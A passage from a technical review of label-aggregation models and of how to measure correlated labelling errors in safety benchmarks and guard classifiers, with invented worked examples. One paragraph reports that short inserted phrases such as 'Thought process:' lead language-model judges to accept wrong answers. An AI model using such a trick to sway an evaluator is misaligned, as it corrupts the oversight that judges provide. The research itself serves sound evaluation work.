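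The error correlations in this experiment follow from the model. Height and colour varied around their class averages with a standard deviation of 0.8. If each annotator's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the threshold is 0, each annotator errs on about 14% of the pictures. Two colour annotators both err on 7.7% of them, which gives $\varphi \approx 0.45$. A colour annotator and a height annotator both err on only 2.1%, the rate expected if their errors were independent. GLAD can't produce both correlations, because it implies a positive correlation between any two competent annotators whenever difficulty varies.

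Their most realistic test used 240 photographs, and 40 annotators per photograph said whether they could see a duck. Of the photographs, 100 showed ducks, 50 Canada geese, 50 grebes and 40 no clearly visible bird. The annotators fell into roughly three groups: people who recognised ducks, people who also counted grebes as ducks, and people who counted both grebes and geese as ducks. The multidimensional model labelled 75.4% of the photographs correctly, majority voting 68.3% and GLAD 60.4%. Answering "no duck" every time would have been correct for 58.3%.

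GLAD probably did badly here because it treats agreement with the crowd as ability, and much of the crowd shared a misconception about grebes. It also has no term for an annotator's bias towards answering yes. In the paper's simulations, GLAD did worse than majority voting once annotators' thresholds varied widely.

Extra dimensions require more labels. With two dimensions, the model estimates two numbers for every photograph, and 40 labels per photograph are plenty for that. With the three or five labels that most projects collect, the estimates would stay close to their prior values.

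### Kinds of item

Other models sort items into a few kinds instead of placing each on a scale. Ghahramani and Kim (2003), in *Bayesian Classifier Combination*, give each item a switch that makes it easy or hard. On easy items all annotators share one confusion matrix $E$, with a small error rate $\varepsilon$. On hard items each annotator uses a personal confusion matrix. If a share $d$ of the items is hard, then

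$$\Pr(y_i \mid z_i = k) = d\prod_j C^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}} + (1-d)\prod_j E_{k,\,y_{ij}}.$$

The example with easy and hard prompts has this form, with $d = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and an error rate of 0.41 on hard prompts. The switch can also describe the weapon prompts, because the matrix for hard items may have a high error rate for harmless prompts and a low one for harmful prompts. It can't describe two pools with different hard items, because each item is either hard or easy for everybody.

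Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, remove that restriction by dividing each class into subtypes. An item of class $k$ belongs to subtype $m$ with probability $\rho_{km}$, and every annotator has a separate row of label probabilities for every subtype:

$$\Pr(y_i \mid z_i = k) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \rho_{km} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{km,\,y_{ij}}.$$

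In the duck task, the class "no duck" would have three subtypes: goose, grebe and no bird. People who mistake only grebes for ducks would have a high error rate on the grebe subtype, and people who mistake both grebes and geese for ducks would have a high error rate on both subtypes. If both groups followed their rules perfectly, the correlation between one group's errors and the other's would be 0.47 across the 140 photographs without ducks, but their errors would be independent within each subtype.

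With one subtype per class, the formula is the same as Dawid–Skene's, and with enough subtypes it can reproduce any dependence between annotators. This flexibility brings back the problem of prompts that fool most annotators. We may be able to tell from the labels that a cluster of items exists, but not which class it belongs to, such as whether grebes should count as ducks.

### Direct links between annotators

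None of these models has a natural place for near-copies, whose shared mistakes come from the annotators and not from any feature of the items. Ghahramani and Kim therefore add a weight $W_{jl}$ for each pair of annotators:

$$\Pr(y_i \mid z_i = k) = \frac{1}{Z_k}\exp\Big(\sum_j V^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}} + \sum_{j<l} W_{jl}\,[y_{ij} = y_{il}]\Big).$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two annotators give the same label and 0 otherwise, so a positive $W_{jl}$ makes them agree more often than they would from accuracy alone. The constant $Z_k$ makes the probabilities of all possible vote patterns sum to 1. Computing it exactly means summing over all the patterns, and the number of patterns doubles with each extra yes/no annotator.

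They tested four versions on classifiers trained for satellite images, handwritten digits and DNA sequences. In one experiment they trained several copies of the same type of classifier on separate parts of the data. These are the percentages of wrong labels:

| | Satellite | Digits | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 15.1 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| Independent errors | 15.1 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Easy/hard switch | 14.9 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
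| Pair weights | 15.2 | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| Switch and pair weights | 14.1 | 2.9 | 8.9 |

The switch made almost no difference, and on the DNA data the pair weights increased the errors on 686 test items from 52 to 62. Ghahramani and Kim suspect that this data set was too small and too unbalanced for the model to learn the weights. They also gave every model the true labels for several hundred items. A variant that treated those labels as one more fallible classifier did less well in early trials. *Bayesian Classifier Combination* (2012), the published version, notes that the method applies to human assessors as well as classifiers.

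### Groups with a common source

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, represent near-copies as noisy versions of one hidden opinion. Each group $g$ of annotators has a hidden yes/no opinion $\alpha_g$, which depends on the true label with its own sensitivity and specificity. The members of the group see only that opinion. A member's overall sensitivity is therefore

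$$\Pr(\alpha_g = 1 \mid z = 1)\,\psi_j + \Pr(\alpha_g = 0 \mid z = 1)\,(1 - \eta_j),$$

where $\psi_j$ and $\eta_j$ are the probabilities that annotator $j$ repeats a yes and a no correctly. The groups' opinions are independent given the true label, so ten members of one group can never supply more evidence than their common source does.

The model also gives a way to find the groups without gold labels. Under independence, the covariance between two annotators' labels is a product of one factor for each annotator, so for any four annotators

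$$c_{12}\,c_{34} - c_{14}\,c_{32} = 0.$$

Suppose all four annotators err on 5% of prompts, half of the prompts are harmful, and annotators 1 and 2 are near-copies with $\varphi = 0.9$. Their covariance is 0.245 and every other pair's is 0.2025, so the expression above is about 0.009 instead of 0. For each pair of annotators, Jaffe and colleagues add up the absolute values of such differences. They cluster the annotators by these sums and fit Dawid–Skene within each group and then across groups.

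This test cannot find ordinary shared difficulty. If all four annotators come from the same pool with $\varphi = 0.30$, every covariance is 0.217 and the differences are all zero. The test detects only pairs that are more alike than the other pairs, so a panel whose members all share the same mistakes to the same degree looks independent.

They applied it to a competition to find cancer mutations in DNA, where laboratories submitted about a hundred programs and each data set had more than 100,000 cases. The table gives the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, in percent.

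| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single program | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Majority vote | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Independence, estimated accuracies | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Independence, true accuracies | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Groups | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Giving the independent model the programs' true accuracies did not help, so its errors came from the independence assumption, not from poor accuracy estimates. The grouped model did better on all three data sets, although the best single program beat it on the second.

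In simulations with 20 classifiers, when the correlated group had at most six members, the method nearly matched a rule that used the true model. It began to misidentify larger groups. Fitting Dawid–Skene inside a group requires at least three members, so the method has difficulty with a lone pair of near-identical classifiers.

### Correlations that depend on the true label

Annotators may fail together on harmful prompts and separately on harmless ones. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, allow for this by giving each class its own pair weights, which they call couplings. Their equation comes from the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours:

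$$\Pr(y \mid z = k) = \frac{1}{Z_k}\exp\Big(\sum_j h^{(k)}_j y_j + \sum_{j<l} W^{(k)}_{jl}\,y_j y_l\Big), \qquad y_j \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $h^{(k)}_j$ sets how readily judge $j$ says yes on items of class $k$, and $W^{(k)}_{jl}$ sets how strongly judges $j$ and $l$ tend to say yes together. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of a yes as

$$b_0 + \sum_j \big(h^{(1)}_j - h^{(0)}_j\big)\,y_j + \sum_{j<l}\big(W^{(1)}_{jl} - W^{(0)}_{jl}\big)\,y_j y_l.$$

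The last sum contains products of votes, so the optimal rule is quadratic in the votes. If the couplings are the same in both classes, these products cancel and a weighted vote is optimal again, but its weights generally differ from the ones computed from each judge's sensitivity and specificity alone.

Two annotators are enough to show the effect of the quadratic term. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful, and each annotator mislabels 5% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. Their errors are independent on harmless prompts but correlated on harmful ones, with $\varphi = 0.30$.

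| Votes for "harmful" | Log-odds of harm, independence | Log-odds of harm, true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.9 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The first "harmful" vote adds 3.6 to the log-odds that the item is harmful, and the second adds 6.3. A weighted vote can't reproduce this, because it gives two equally good annotators the same fixed weight. Two "harmless" votes leave a 1.8% chance that the item is harmful instead of 0.3%, and when the votes split, "harmless" is the better guess.

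The paper's own three-judge example is more extreme. The independent model gives class 1 a probability of 97% when the correct figure is 4%, even though it uses each judge's true error rates. But two of the three judges say yes to more than 90% of the negative items and fewer than 30% of the positive ones, so the example is better evidence that such a large error can happen than that it is likely.

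### Why adding judges does not repair the independent rule

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the independent rule can stay worse than the best rule however many judges vote. In their simplest case, each judge says yes half the time in both classes. On negative items about half of the judges say yes, while on positive items nearly all say yes or nearly all say no. A single vote gives no information about the class, so the independent rule ignores the votes and always picks the more common class. A rule that uses how lopsided the vote is makes almost no errors when the panel is large.

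They then extend the result to judges who are individually better than chance. For example, the theorem's conditions hold when 93% of judges say "harmful" on 80% of harmful prompts, 7% say so on the other 20%, and 20% say so on harmless prompts. As the panel grows, the independent rule's probability that a prompt in the 7% group is harmless approaches 1, so it misses a fifth of all harmful prompts. The best rule labels these prompts correctly because 7% is too low for a harmless prompt.

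This depends on the disguised prompts getting fewer "harmful" votes than harmless prompts do, and on gold labels to show which clusters of prompts are harmful.

Another theorem covers a shared hidden factor. Suppose 10% of prompts are harmful, and a judge's log-odds of labelling a prompt correctly vary from prompt to prompt with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. With a very large panel, the rule that assumes judges err independently follows the simple majority and mislabels 15.9% of prompts, which is worse than the 10% mislabelled by calling every prompt harmless. The best rule requires more than 90% of judges to say "harmful" and mislabels 7.0%. The hidden factor here is difficulty, so an item-response model with one score per item would already find the better rule.

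### The results on language-model judges

Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is accurate. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted each aggregation model without gold labels and averaged its test accuracy over 20 random splits.

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
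|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote, independent errors | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Couplings shared by both classes | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Separate couplings for each class | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

These gains are large compared with the roughly one point that GLAD usually adds to majority voting. On relevance and toxicity, most of the gain comes from the shared couplings.

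The toxicity figures measure agreement with people, not accuracy against a written standard. The reference label is "toxic" if at least half of a comment's human annotators said so, so a mistake that most of them made counts as the right answer, and judges who share it are marked correct. The sample has 1,000 comments from each quarter of the scale, so for half of the comments, between 25% and 75% of people had said "toxic".

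The comparison may also overstate the new models' advantage. The paper states that its authors "manually tune the hyperparameters (if any) for best performance". If they measured performance against the gold labels, those labels influenced the fitting, and models with more hyperparameters had more to gain from tuning. The comparison also includes no model with item difficulty, so it does not show how much of the improvement a difficulty score would have delivered.

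### Confounders that sway the judges

A pair weight shows that two judges agree too often, but not why. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for the causes, which they call confounders. A confounder is a property, such as length or writing style, that affects several judges' scores but isn't part of the quality they are supposed to judge.

One version, CARE-SVD, starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits it into two parts:

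$$\Theta = S - L.$$

The matrix $S$ is mostly zeros, and its nonzero off-diagonal entries represent direct links between pairs of judges. The matrix $L$ has low rank, with one dimension for each hidden factor. CARE-SVD treats the strongest factor in $L$ as true quality and the rest as confounders. If length affected most judges' ratings more than quality did, CARE-SVD would mistake length for quality. The paper suggests using a small set of human ratings to guard against this.

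CARE-Tensor, the version for categories and preferences, assumes that quality and a confounder each take two values, giving four kinds of item. It sorts the judges into three groups whose scores are independent of one another within each kind of item, then averages the products of three scores, one from each group. These averages determine the typical scores for each kind. In effect, each class has two subtypes, as in Li, Rubinstein and Cohn's model.

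Panels of 11 to 20 small language models produced these accuracies, in percent:

| Data set | Majority | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.7 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8 | 54.8 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
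| Summarize | 60.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beats all three older methods on every data set, and the only baseline that beats it is MACE, at 73.5% on PKU-SAFER. GLAD, which gives each item one difficulty score, stays within about three points of majority vote on five of the six data sets, so a single score recovers little of the confounder model's gain. CARE-SVD is less reliable and falls eight points below majority vote on SHP.

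The paper also tests a shared bias like the one that makes annotators flag every weapon. Short phrases such as "Thought process:" can lead language-model judges to accept a wrong answer. Across six such tricks, the majority vote accepted 44% to 67% of the wrong answers, while CARE-Tensor accepted 0% to 50%.

The fitted confounders are only partly interpretable. On a set of peer reviews, the strongest one had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, consistent with a bias towards long texts. On PKU-SAFER, the closest match was again length, but the correlation was only 0.12, so most of what that confounder captures is unidentified.

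### What the extra structure costs

The table shows how many parameters each model needs for yes/no labels, excluding those estimated for individual items. The counts are for two dimensions, three subtypes per class, three groups and one yes/no confounder.

| Model | 6 annotators | 100 annotators | What the fitted dependence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | 13 | 201 | It has none |
| Easy/hard switch | 15 | 203 | Some items are hard for everyone |
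| Several dimensions | 18 | 300 | Which features each annotator uses |
| Groups | 19 | 207 | Who shares a source |
| Subtypes | 41 | 605 | Which kinds of item fool whom |
| Shared couplings | 28 | 5,151 | Which pairs agree too often |
| Couplings for each class | 43 | 10,101 | The same, separately for each class |
| CARE-Tensor | 48 | 5,453 | A hidden property that sways the judges |

Couplings suit a small panel of language models, because every judge can label every item. In a large crowd, most pairs of annotators share few items, so there is little data for estimating their coupling. Missing votes are also a problem, because the coupling formula covers the full set of votes and the software has to sum over every value a missing vote could have taken. In the switch and subtype models, a missing vote drops out of the product.

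For CARE-Tensor, the number of items that guarantees a given precision also grows with the inverse square of the share of items in the rarest combination of quality and confounder. If that combination makes up 1% of the items instead of 10%, the guarantee requires a hundred times as many items.

Couplings can also reflect item difficulty. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a weak hidden factor acting on all judges produces nearly the same votes as an Ising model whose coupling for judges $j$ and $l$ is a product $\lambda_j \lambda_l$, where $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the factor affects judge $j$. If a panel's fitted couplings are close to such products, one difficulty score would describe the panel almost as well. If a pair's coupling is far above its product, the two judges share dependence that the difficulty score misses, as two versions of the same model might.

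## What can these models tell us about correlated error in safety data?

A company might train a harm filter on one team's labels and test it on another's. If both teams label a harmful prompt "harmless", the filter learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct. The company therefore needs to know how much more often the two datasets are wrong on the same item than their separate error rates predict.

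For harmful items, this excess is the covariance between the teams' errors, $\Pr(\text{both miss}) - e_A e_B$, where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the miss rates of teams A and B. Dividing it by $\sqrt{e_A(1-e_A)\,e_B(1-e_B)}$ gives the error correlation $\varphi$. Harmless items need a separate calculation, because two teams can raise false alarms on the same harmless items without missing the same harmful ones.

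Aggregation models can't estimate the rate of correlated error from final labels alone. One label per item from each team is too few to fit Dawid–Skene, and even with unlimited votes, the models couldn't identify harmful items that most annotators call harmless. Someone has to check the labels, including unanimous ones, and developers of harm classifiers have already done some of this checking.

### Audits of harm benchmarks

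A guard model is a classifier that screens prompts or responses for harmful content. Developers test guards on public benchmarks, and some have re-examined the items where their guard disagrees with the gold label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that Astroware AI did this for 1,420 prompts, judging each against the company's own written safety policy. The company concluded that the gold label was wrong on 731 prompts and the guard on 648, and that 41 were too ambiguous to settle.

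The wrong gold labels were almost all on one side. Where the guard had passed a prompt and the gold label was "harmful", the gold label was wrong 77% of the time. Where the guard had flagged a prompt and the gold label was "safe", it was wrong only 3% of the time. These percentages imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms. The prompts with a gold label of "harmful" included "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination". After the corrections, the miss rate of the smaller of the company's two guards fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%. (For the larger guard, the paper gives two conflicting miss rates before correction, 7.7% and 9.6%.)

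The paper calls the corrected rates conservative because the review didn't reach every disagreement and the ambiguous prompts still count as errors. But the review never covered harmful prompts that both the guard and the benchmark treat as safe. On a hypothetical benchmark with 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled safe, a guard with the same raw error rates would have 95 apparent misses. Reviewing them all would leave about 22 real misses among 927 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 2.4%. If 1% of the 957 prompts that the guard and benchmark both treat as safe were really harmful, the true miss rate would be 3.4%. If 5% were, it would be 7.2%. An audit of disagreements can't detect these shared errors, which are the ones that matter here.

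The audit also does not distinguish two kinds of wrong label. An annotator can misapply the benchmark's policy, or apply it correctly when the company's policy is different. A joke about men, for example, may break a strict rule on demographic humour but be allowed under a looser one. To separate these cases, reviewers would have to judge each prompt twice, once under each policy.

Policy differences can produce a large error correlation between teams whose own mistakes are unrelated. Suppose two teams apply the same policy and each independently misses 4% of the prompts it prohibits. The adjudicator's policy is stricter, and 3% of the prompts it counts as harmful are ones that both teams correctly allowed under their own policy. Measured against the adjudicator, each team misses 6.9% of harmful prompts, and both miss 3.2%, compared with the 0.5% expected if their errors were independent.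 The error correlation on these prompts is $\varphi \approx 0.42$.

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, inspected by hand some of their guard model's errors on five benchmarks. Some were real mistakes, in which the guard reacted to trigger words in innocent sentences or missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. Others came from problems in the gold labels, and most of those problems would also distort a comparison between two labelling teams.

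| Problem | Example | Effect on two teams scored against this gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful gold label | "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" (gold label: safe) | Two careful teams both look wrong |
| Missing context | "Yes, that is the one." (gold label: unsafe, based on the whole conversation) | Both teams miss it unless they see the conversation |
| Open policy question | First-person accounts of injury or past self-harm (gold label: unsafe) | Both teams look wrong if their policy allows such accounts |

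All three problems raise the measured $\varphi$, but they need different remedies. Better gold labels would fix the hit man example, and showing annotators the whole conversation would fix the fragment example. For the accounts of self-harm, someone has to decide what the policy should be.

Zaratiana and colleagues give no counts, so their examples don't show how common each problem is. The examples do include benchmark labels that are too lenient, which Astroware AI almost never found. Both groups also have a stake in the result, since every gold label they overturn makes their own guard look better.

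Guards trained on the same policy can also make the same mistakes. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) describe a second guard that screens a chatbot's responses, with training data built on the same policy text as the prompt guard's. They see this as an advantage because a company can compare the two guards' verdicts on a conversation and investigate any disagreement. But if the policy text leaves out a kind of harm, both guards will probably miss it, leaving no disagreement to investigate. The paper leaves testing them together to future work.

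### Checking labels with an item-response model

An item-response model can search a benchmark for suspicious labels without new gold labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) treats 114 language models as students and the benchmark's labels as the answer key. If weak models match a label about half the time and strong models almost never do, the label is probably wrong.

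They use the exam model with guessing and add a ceiling $u_i$, the probability that an arbitrarily able model matches the key:

$$\Pr(\text{model } j \text{ matches the key on item } i) = \lambda_i + (u_i - \lambda_i)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta_i(\alpha_j - d_i)}}.$$

For each item, they fit the model once with $u_i = 1$ and once with $u_i = 0$, and flag the item if $u_i = 0$ gives the higher likelihood. In that case, matching the key becomes less likely as ability rises.

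Land and Bikel ran this method on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and flagged 874. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels, compared with 81.5% for the baseline, GLAD. These percentages depend on reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from the judgements of several other language models, so the reference labels and the flags could share the same mistakes. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but Land and Bikel point out that this doesn't rule out biases that all the models share.

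Before fitting, Land and Bikel remove items on which every generative model gives the same answer, so the items that matter most for shared error never get a score. They also remove a few items that have no clear most popular answer. Adding up the subsets in their paper shows how much these removals affect safety items, in which a model has to choose the better response to a sensitive prompt.

| | Items | Removed before fitting | Flagged |
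|---|---|---|---|
| Five safety subsets | 4,091 | 933 (23%) | 164 |
| All other subsets | 16,895 | 889 (5%) | 710 |

Most of the removed items probably have correct keys, because the models match the key on most of those they answer unanimously. But if the key is wrong and every model makes the same mistake, the item looks the same as one with a correct key. Land and Bikel separately analyse the items on which every model's answer differs from the key.

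Land and Bikel also describe a case that the aggregation model gets wrong, where the weaker models answer an item almost at random while the stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong answer. The votes look the same as when the answer key is wrong, so Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review the item, not as a corrected label. They concede that models with similar training data don't err independently, so the panel contains fewer than 114 independent votes.

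Their comparison of reward models, which score chatbot responses, comes close to measuring shared error between two label sources. On preference items with flagged labels, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, chose the same wrong answer as the benchmark 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, some of which may overlap with the benchmarks. They may also have tuned it too closely to benchmarks of this kind. We can't tell which explanation is right from the model's answers alone.

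Copied labels are a simpler explanation for some shared errors. Land and Bikel found mistakes in older benchmarks that reappeared unchanged in newer ones, sometimes across many variants of an item. Harm benchmarks borrow from each other too. PolyGuardPrompts contains 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, partly translated from an English dataset, so a wrong label that carries over in translation could count 17 times. So an analyst should check that the two datasets have separate labels before estimating any correlation.

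Item difficulty also seems to link the failures of safeguards that companies stack around a language model. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attribute 71% of the association between failures on one model to item difficulty, excluding pairs that include a guard classifier. On a second model, they attribute about half that share to difficulty.

### How to estimate shared error

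None of these audits counts how often two teams mislabel the same harmful item. A study that did so could follow five steps:

1. Both teams label the same random sample of items in their usual way.
2. Each team keeps at least five raw labels per item, as well as its final label.
3. A separate panel labels every item, and the analyst turns its votes into a difficulty score.
4. Experts adjudicate a random sample of items, including some on which everybody agreed.
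5. Within each true class, the analyst compares the number of joint errors with the number that the teams' error rates predict, first ignoring difficulty and then allowing for it.

Raw labels show how likely a team would be to repeat each mistake. Suppose a team takes the majority label of five annotators. If 60% of its annotators would miss a particular harmful prompt, the majority misses it 68% of the time, and another panel of five could easily catch it. If 95% would miss it, the majority almost always does. When the majority misses the prompt, the final label is the same in both cases, and only the raw labels can show the difference. Five ratings per item are also generally enough to identify the beta-binomial model. DICES has safety ratings from several people per item, but this procedure would also need a second team and gold labels.

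For the last step, the analyst sorts the adjudicated harmful items into groups of similar difficulty. If group $h$ has $n_h$ items, of which team A misses $a_h$ and team B misses $b_h$, the expected number of joint misses is

$$\sum_h \frac{a_h\,b_h}{n_h}.$$

This is Littlewood and Miller's formula with groups in place of single items, so it assumes that the teams err independently within each group. Any joint misses beyond the number the formula gives are residual dependence.

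### Two teams and 1,000 harmful prompts

In this invented case, experts have adjudicated 1,000 harmful prompts correctly, and a separate panel has identified 100 of them as hard.

| | Prompts | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Expected if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 60 | 45 | 28 | 27.0 |
| Easy | 900 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All, ignoring difficulty | 1,000 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 4.8 |

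A model that ignores difficulty and treats the teams' errors as independent predicts 4.8 prompts missed by both teams. The actual number is 30, and the error correlation is 0.39. Team B misses 38% of the prompts that team A misses, compared with 6% of all prompts.

Now suppose the company trains a filter that reproduces A's labels exactly, and tests it on B's. The filter misses 80 of the 1,000 harmful prompts (8%). But B labelled only 940 of them harmful, and the filter misses 50 of those, so the measured miss rate is 5.3%. If A's and B's errors were independent, the measured rate would be 8.0%, even with B's mistakes.

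Difficulty predicts 27.3 joint misses, 27.0 on hard prompts and 0.3 on easy ones. That is 22.5 more than the 4.8 expected if errors were independent, which accounts for 89% of the observed excess of 25.2. The correlation between errors is only about 0.04 within the hard prompts and 0.10 within the easy ones.

The joint misses are just as damaging whatever their source, but the 89% figure shows where they come from, which lets the company predict what another team would add. If a third team had B's miss rates in each group and erred independently within groups, all three teams would miss about 12 of the same prompts. A calculation that ignored difficulty would predict 0.3. So the company should probably spend its money on better annotators for the hard prompts rather than on another team like the first two.

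The panel has to be separate, because a difficulty score built from the teams' own labels would absorb any dependence between them. If the analyst instead scored each prompt by how many of the two teams missed it, the formula would predict 30 joint misses on the 30 prompts that both teams missed, and 50 × 30 / 80, or about 19, on the 80 that exactly one team missed. The total of 49 exceeds the 30 actual joint misses, so difficulty seems to explain more joint misses than there were. The result would be the same if B had copied some of its labels from A. Using ten raw labels instead of two final ones would make the problem less obvious but wouldn't remove it.

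A separate panel can also understate how much difficulty explains if its scores are noisy. If the panel put 20 of the 100 hard prompts in the easy group and 20 typical easy prompts in the hard group, difficulty would predict only 18.4 joint misses, and its share of the excess would fall from 89% to 54%. The remaining 46% would look like a direct link between the teams, but most of it would come from the panel's sorting errors.

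The panel should also find the same items hard as the teams do. If both teams rely on language models, the panel should include some too, because human disagreement explained little of the shared error among Kohli's nine judges.

### How precise are these numbers?

The estimate of joint error rests on only 30 of the thousand harmful prompts. The standard error of $\varphi$ is about 0.055, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.28 to 0.50. The teams' errors are clearly correlated, but the strength of the correlation is much less certain.

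The share of the excess that difficulty explains has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so its interval runs from roughly 70% to above 100%. A share above 100% would mean that the teams err together less often than difficulty predicts. The data are therefore consistent both with no residual dependence and with difficulty leaving more than a quarter of the excess unexplained.

The easy group has two joint misses. If errors within the group were independent, the expected number would be a third, and two or more would occur about 4% of the time. The excess could come from residual dependence, such as an ambiguous line in guidelines that both teams use, or from a few hard prompts in the wrong group. The sensible next step is to read the two prompts.

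### Spending the gold labels

If 10% of prompts are harmful, finding 1,000 harmful ones by random sampling takes about 10,000 gold labels. A company can get much of the same information with fewer gold labels by sampling some prompts more heavily and weighting the results to compensate.

Suppose the two teams label 10,000 prompts, including the 1,000 harmful ones above. Of the 9,000 harmless prompts, A wrongly flags 110 and B wrongly flags 80, with 20 flagged by both. The company doesn't know the values in the last column.

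| Final labels | Panel's difficulty | Prompts | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "harmless" | Hard | 828 | 28 |
| Both "harmless" | Easy | 8,032 | 2 |
| Teams disagree | Any | 230 | 80 |
| Both "harmful" | Any | 910 | 890 |

Suppose the company has 1,500 gold labels. It might use 230 on the disagreements, since these show how often each team errs alone. An audit that checked only the disagreements, as the guard-benchmark audits did, would find no joint misses. Using another 270 on prompts that both teams flagged would find about six of the 20 joint false alarms.

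That leaves 1,000 for the 8,860 prompts that both teams called harmless. A simple random sample of these would contain only about three of the 30 joint misses, and the estimated total would have a standard error of about 15. If the company takes 500 from the hard prompts and 500 from the easy ones, it should find about 17 joint misses. In the estimate, each miss from the hard group counts as 1.7 misses and each from the easy group counts as 16. This split reduces the standard error to about 7.

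This lower figure is somewhat misleading. The sample of 500 easy prompts will probably contain no joint misses, which would make the estimate for that group zero. But if the easy group had 46 joint misses, a sample of this size would still contain none about 5% of the time. To rule out more than ten joint misses among the easy prompts with the same confidence, the company would need about 2,100 gold labels for that group. The difficulty score makes the hard prompts easier to check, but the company still has to test the assumption that the easy ones have few joint misses.

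An analyst shouldn't use the same gold labels both to choose the cut-off between easy and hard prompts and to calculate how much difficulty explains. The cut-off will tend to fit chance patterns in that sample, and the share attributed to difficulty will come out too high. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) avoids this problem when combining votes from panels of automated judges. It uses half of the items to fit the aggregation method and the other half to measure its performance, and repeats this for 100 random splits. The same approach would work here, although each half would contain fewer joint misses.

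Li also found a reason to keep less accurate annotators on the difficulty panel. On four sets of paired responses, the full judge panels produced better probabilities than the five most accurate judges alone. On RewardBench 2, which had 174 reward models as judges, the average log loss (a penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer) was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five. Selecting the most accurate judges often improved raw accuracy, but weaker judges' disagreements helped identify uncertain items, which is the purpose of a difficulty score. These were preference labels with gold answers for half of the items, so the result may not carry over to harm labels with few gold answers.

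### When the experts share the blind spot

Everything above assumes that the adjudicators are right. Suppose there are another 40 harmful prompts, disguised so well that both teams, the panel and the experts all call them harmless. The experts' labels would still give the numbers in the example, and the data would contain no sign of the error.

| | According to the experts | True |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 1,000 | 1,040 |
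| Missed by both teams | 30 | 70 |
| Error correlation $\varphi$ | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Share of the excess that difficulty explains | 89% | 32% |

The share falls because the panel agrees on the disguised prompts and so scores them as easy. More gold labels from the same experts would make the wrong answer more precise. Adjudicators with information the teams lacked, such as the full conversation or specialist knowledge of chemistry or fraud, would help more. A second, independent group of experts could also re-adjudicate some of the prompts everybody called harmless. Any harmful prompts they found would show that the blind spot exists, but finding none wouldn't rule it out.

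An evaluator could also plant prompts that were written to be harmful or harmless, so that their true labels are known. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes training data like this, where each category of harmful request has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The evaluator could mix such pairs into both teams' work and count how often both teams miss the same harmful prompt.

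Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their response guard on 332 matched pairs, each with one prompt and two responses, one safe and one that turned harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, neither in 40.4%, and only the safe one in none. Its judgments depended mostly on the prompt and little on the response. Almost every harmful response in its training data was harmful from the first word, so training did little to teach it to use the rest of the response. Two teams that both judged mainly by the prompt would make the same mistakes, and ordinary samples with few responses that turn harmful partway through would hardly show it.

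Planted labels can also be wrong. When Land and Bikel read the items they had flagged, the most common cause of bad labels was a mechanical rule for constructing them, such as counting a response as better because it met a formatting requirement. The planted prompts therefore need checking too, ideally by people who know what the writer intended. Because the evaluator decides how many disguised prompts to plant, the results show whether both teams can be fooled in the same way, but not how often this happens in real data.
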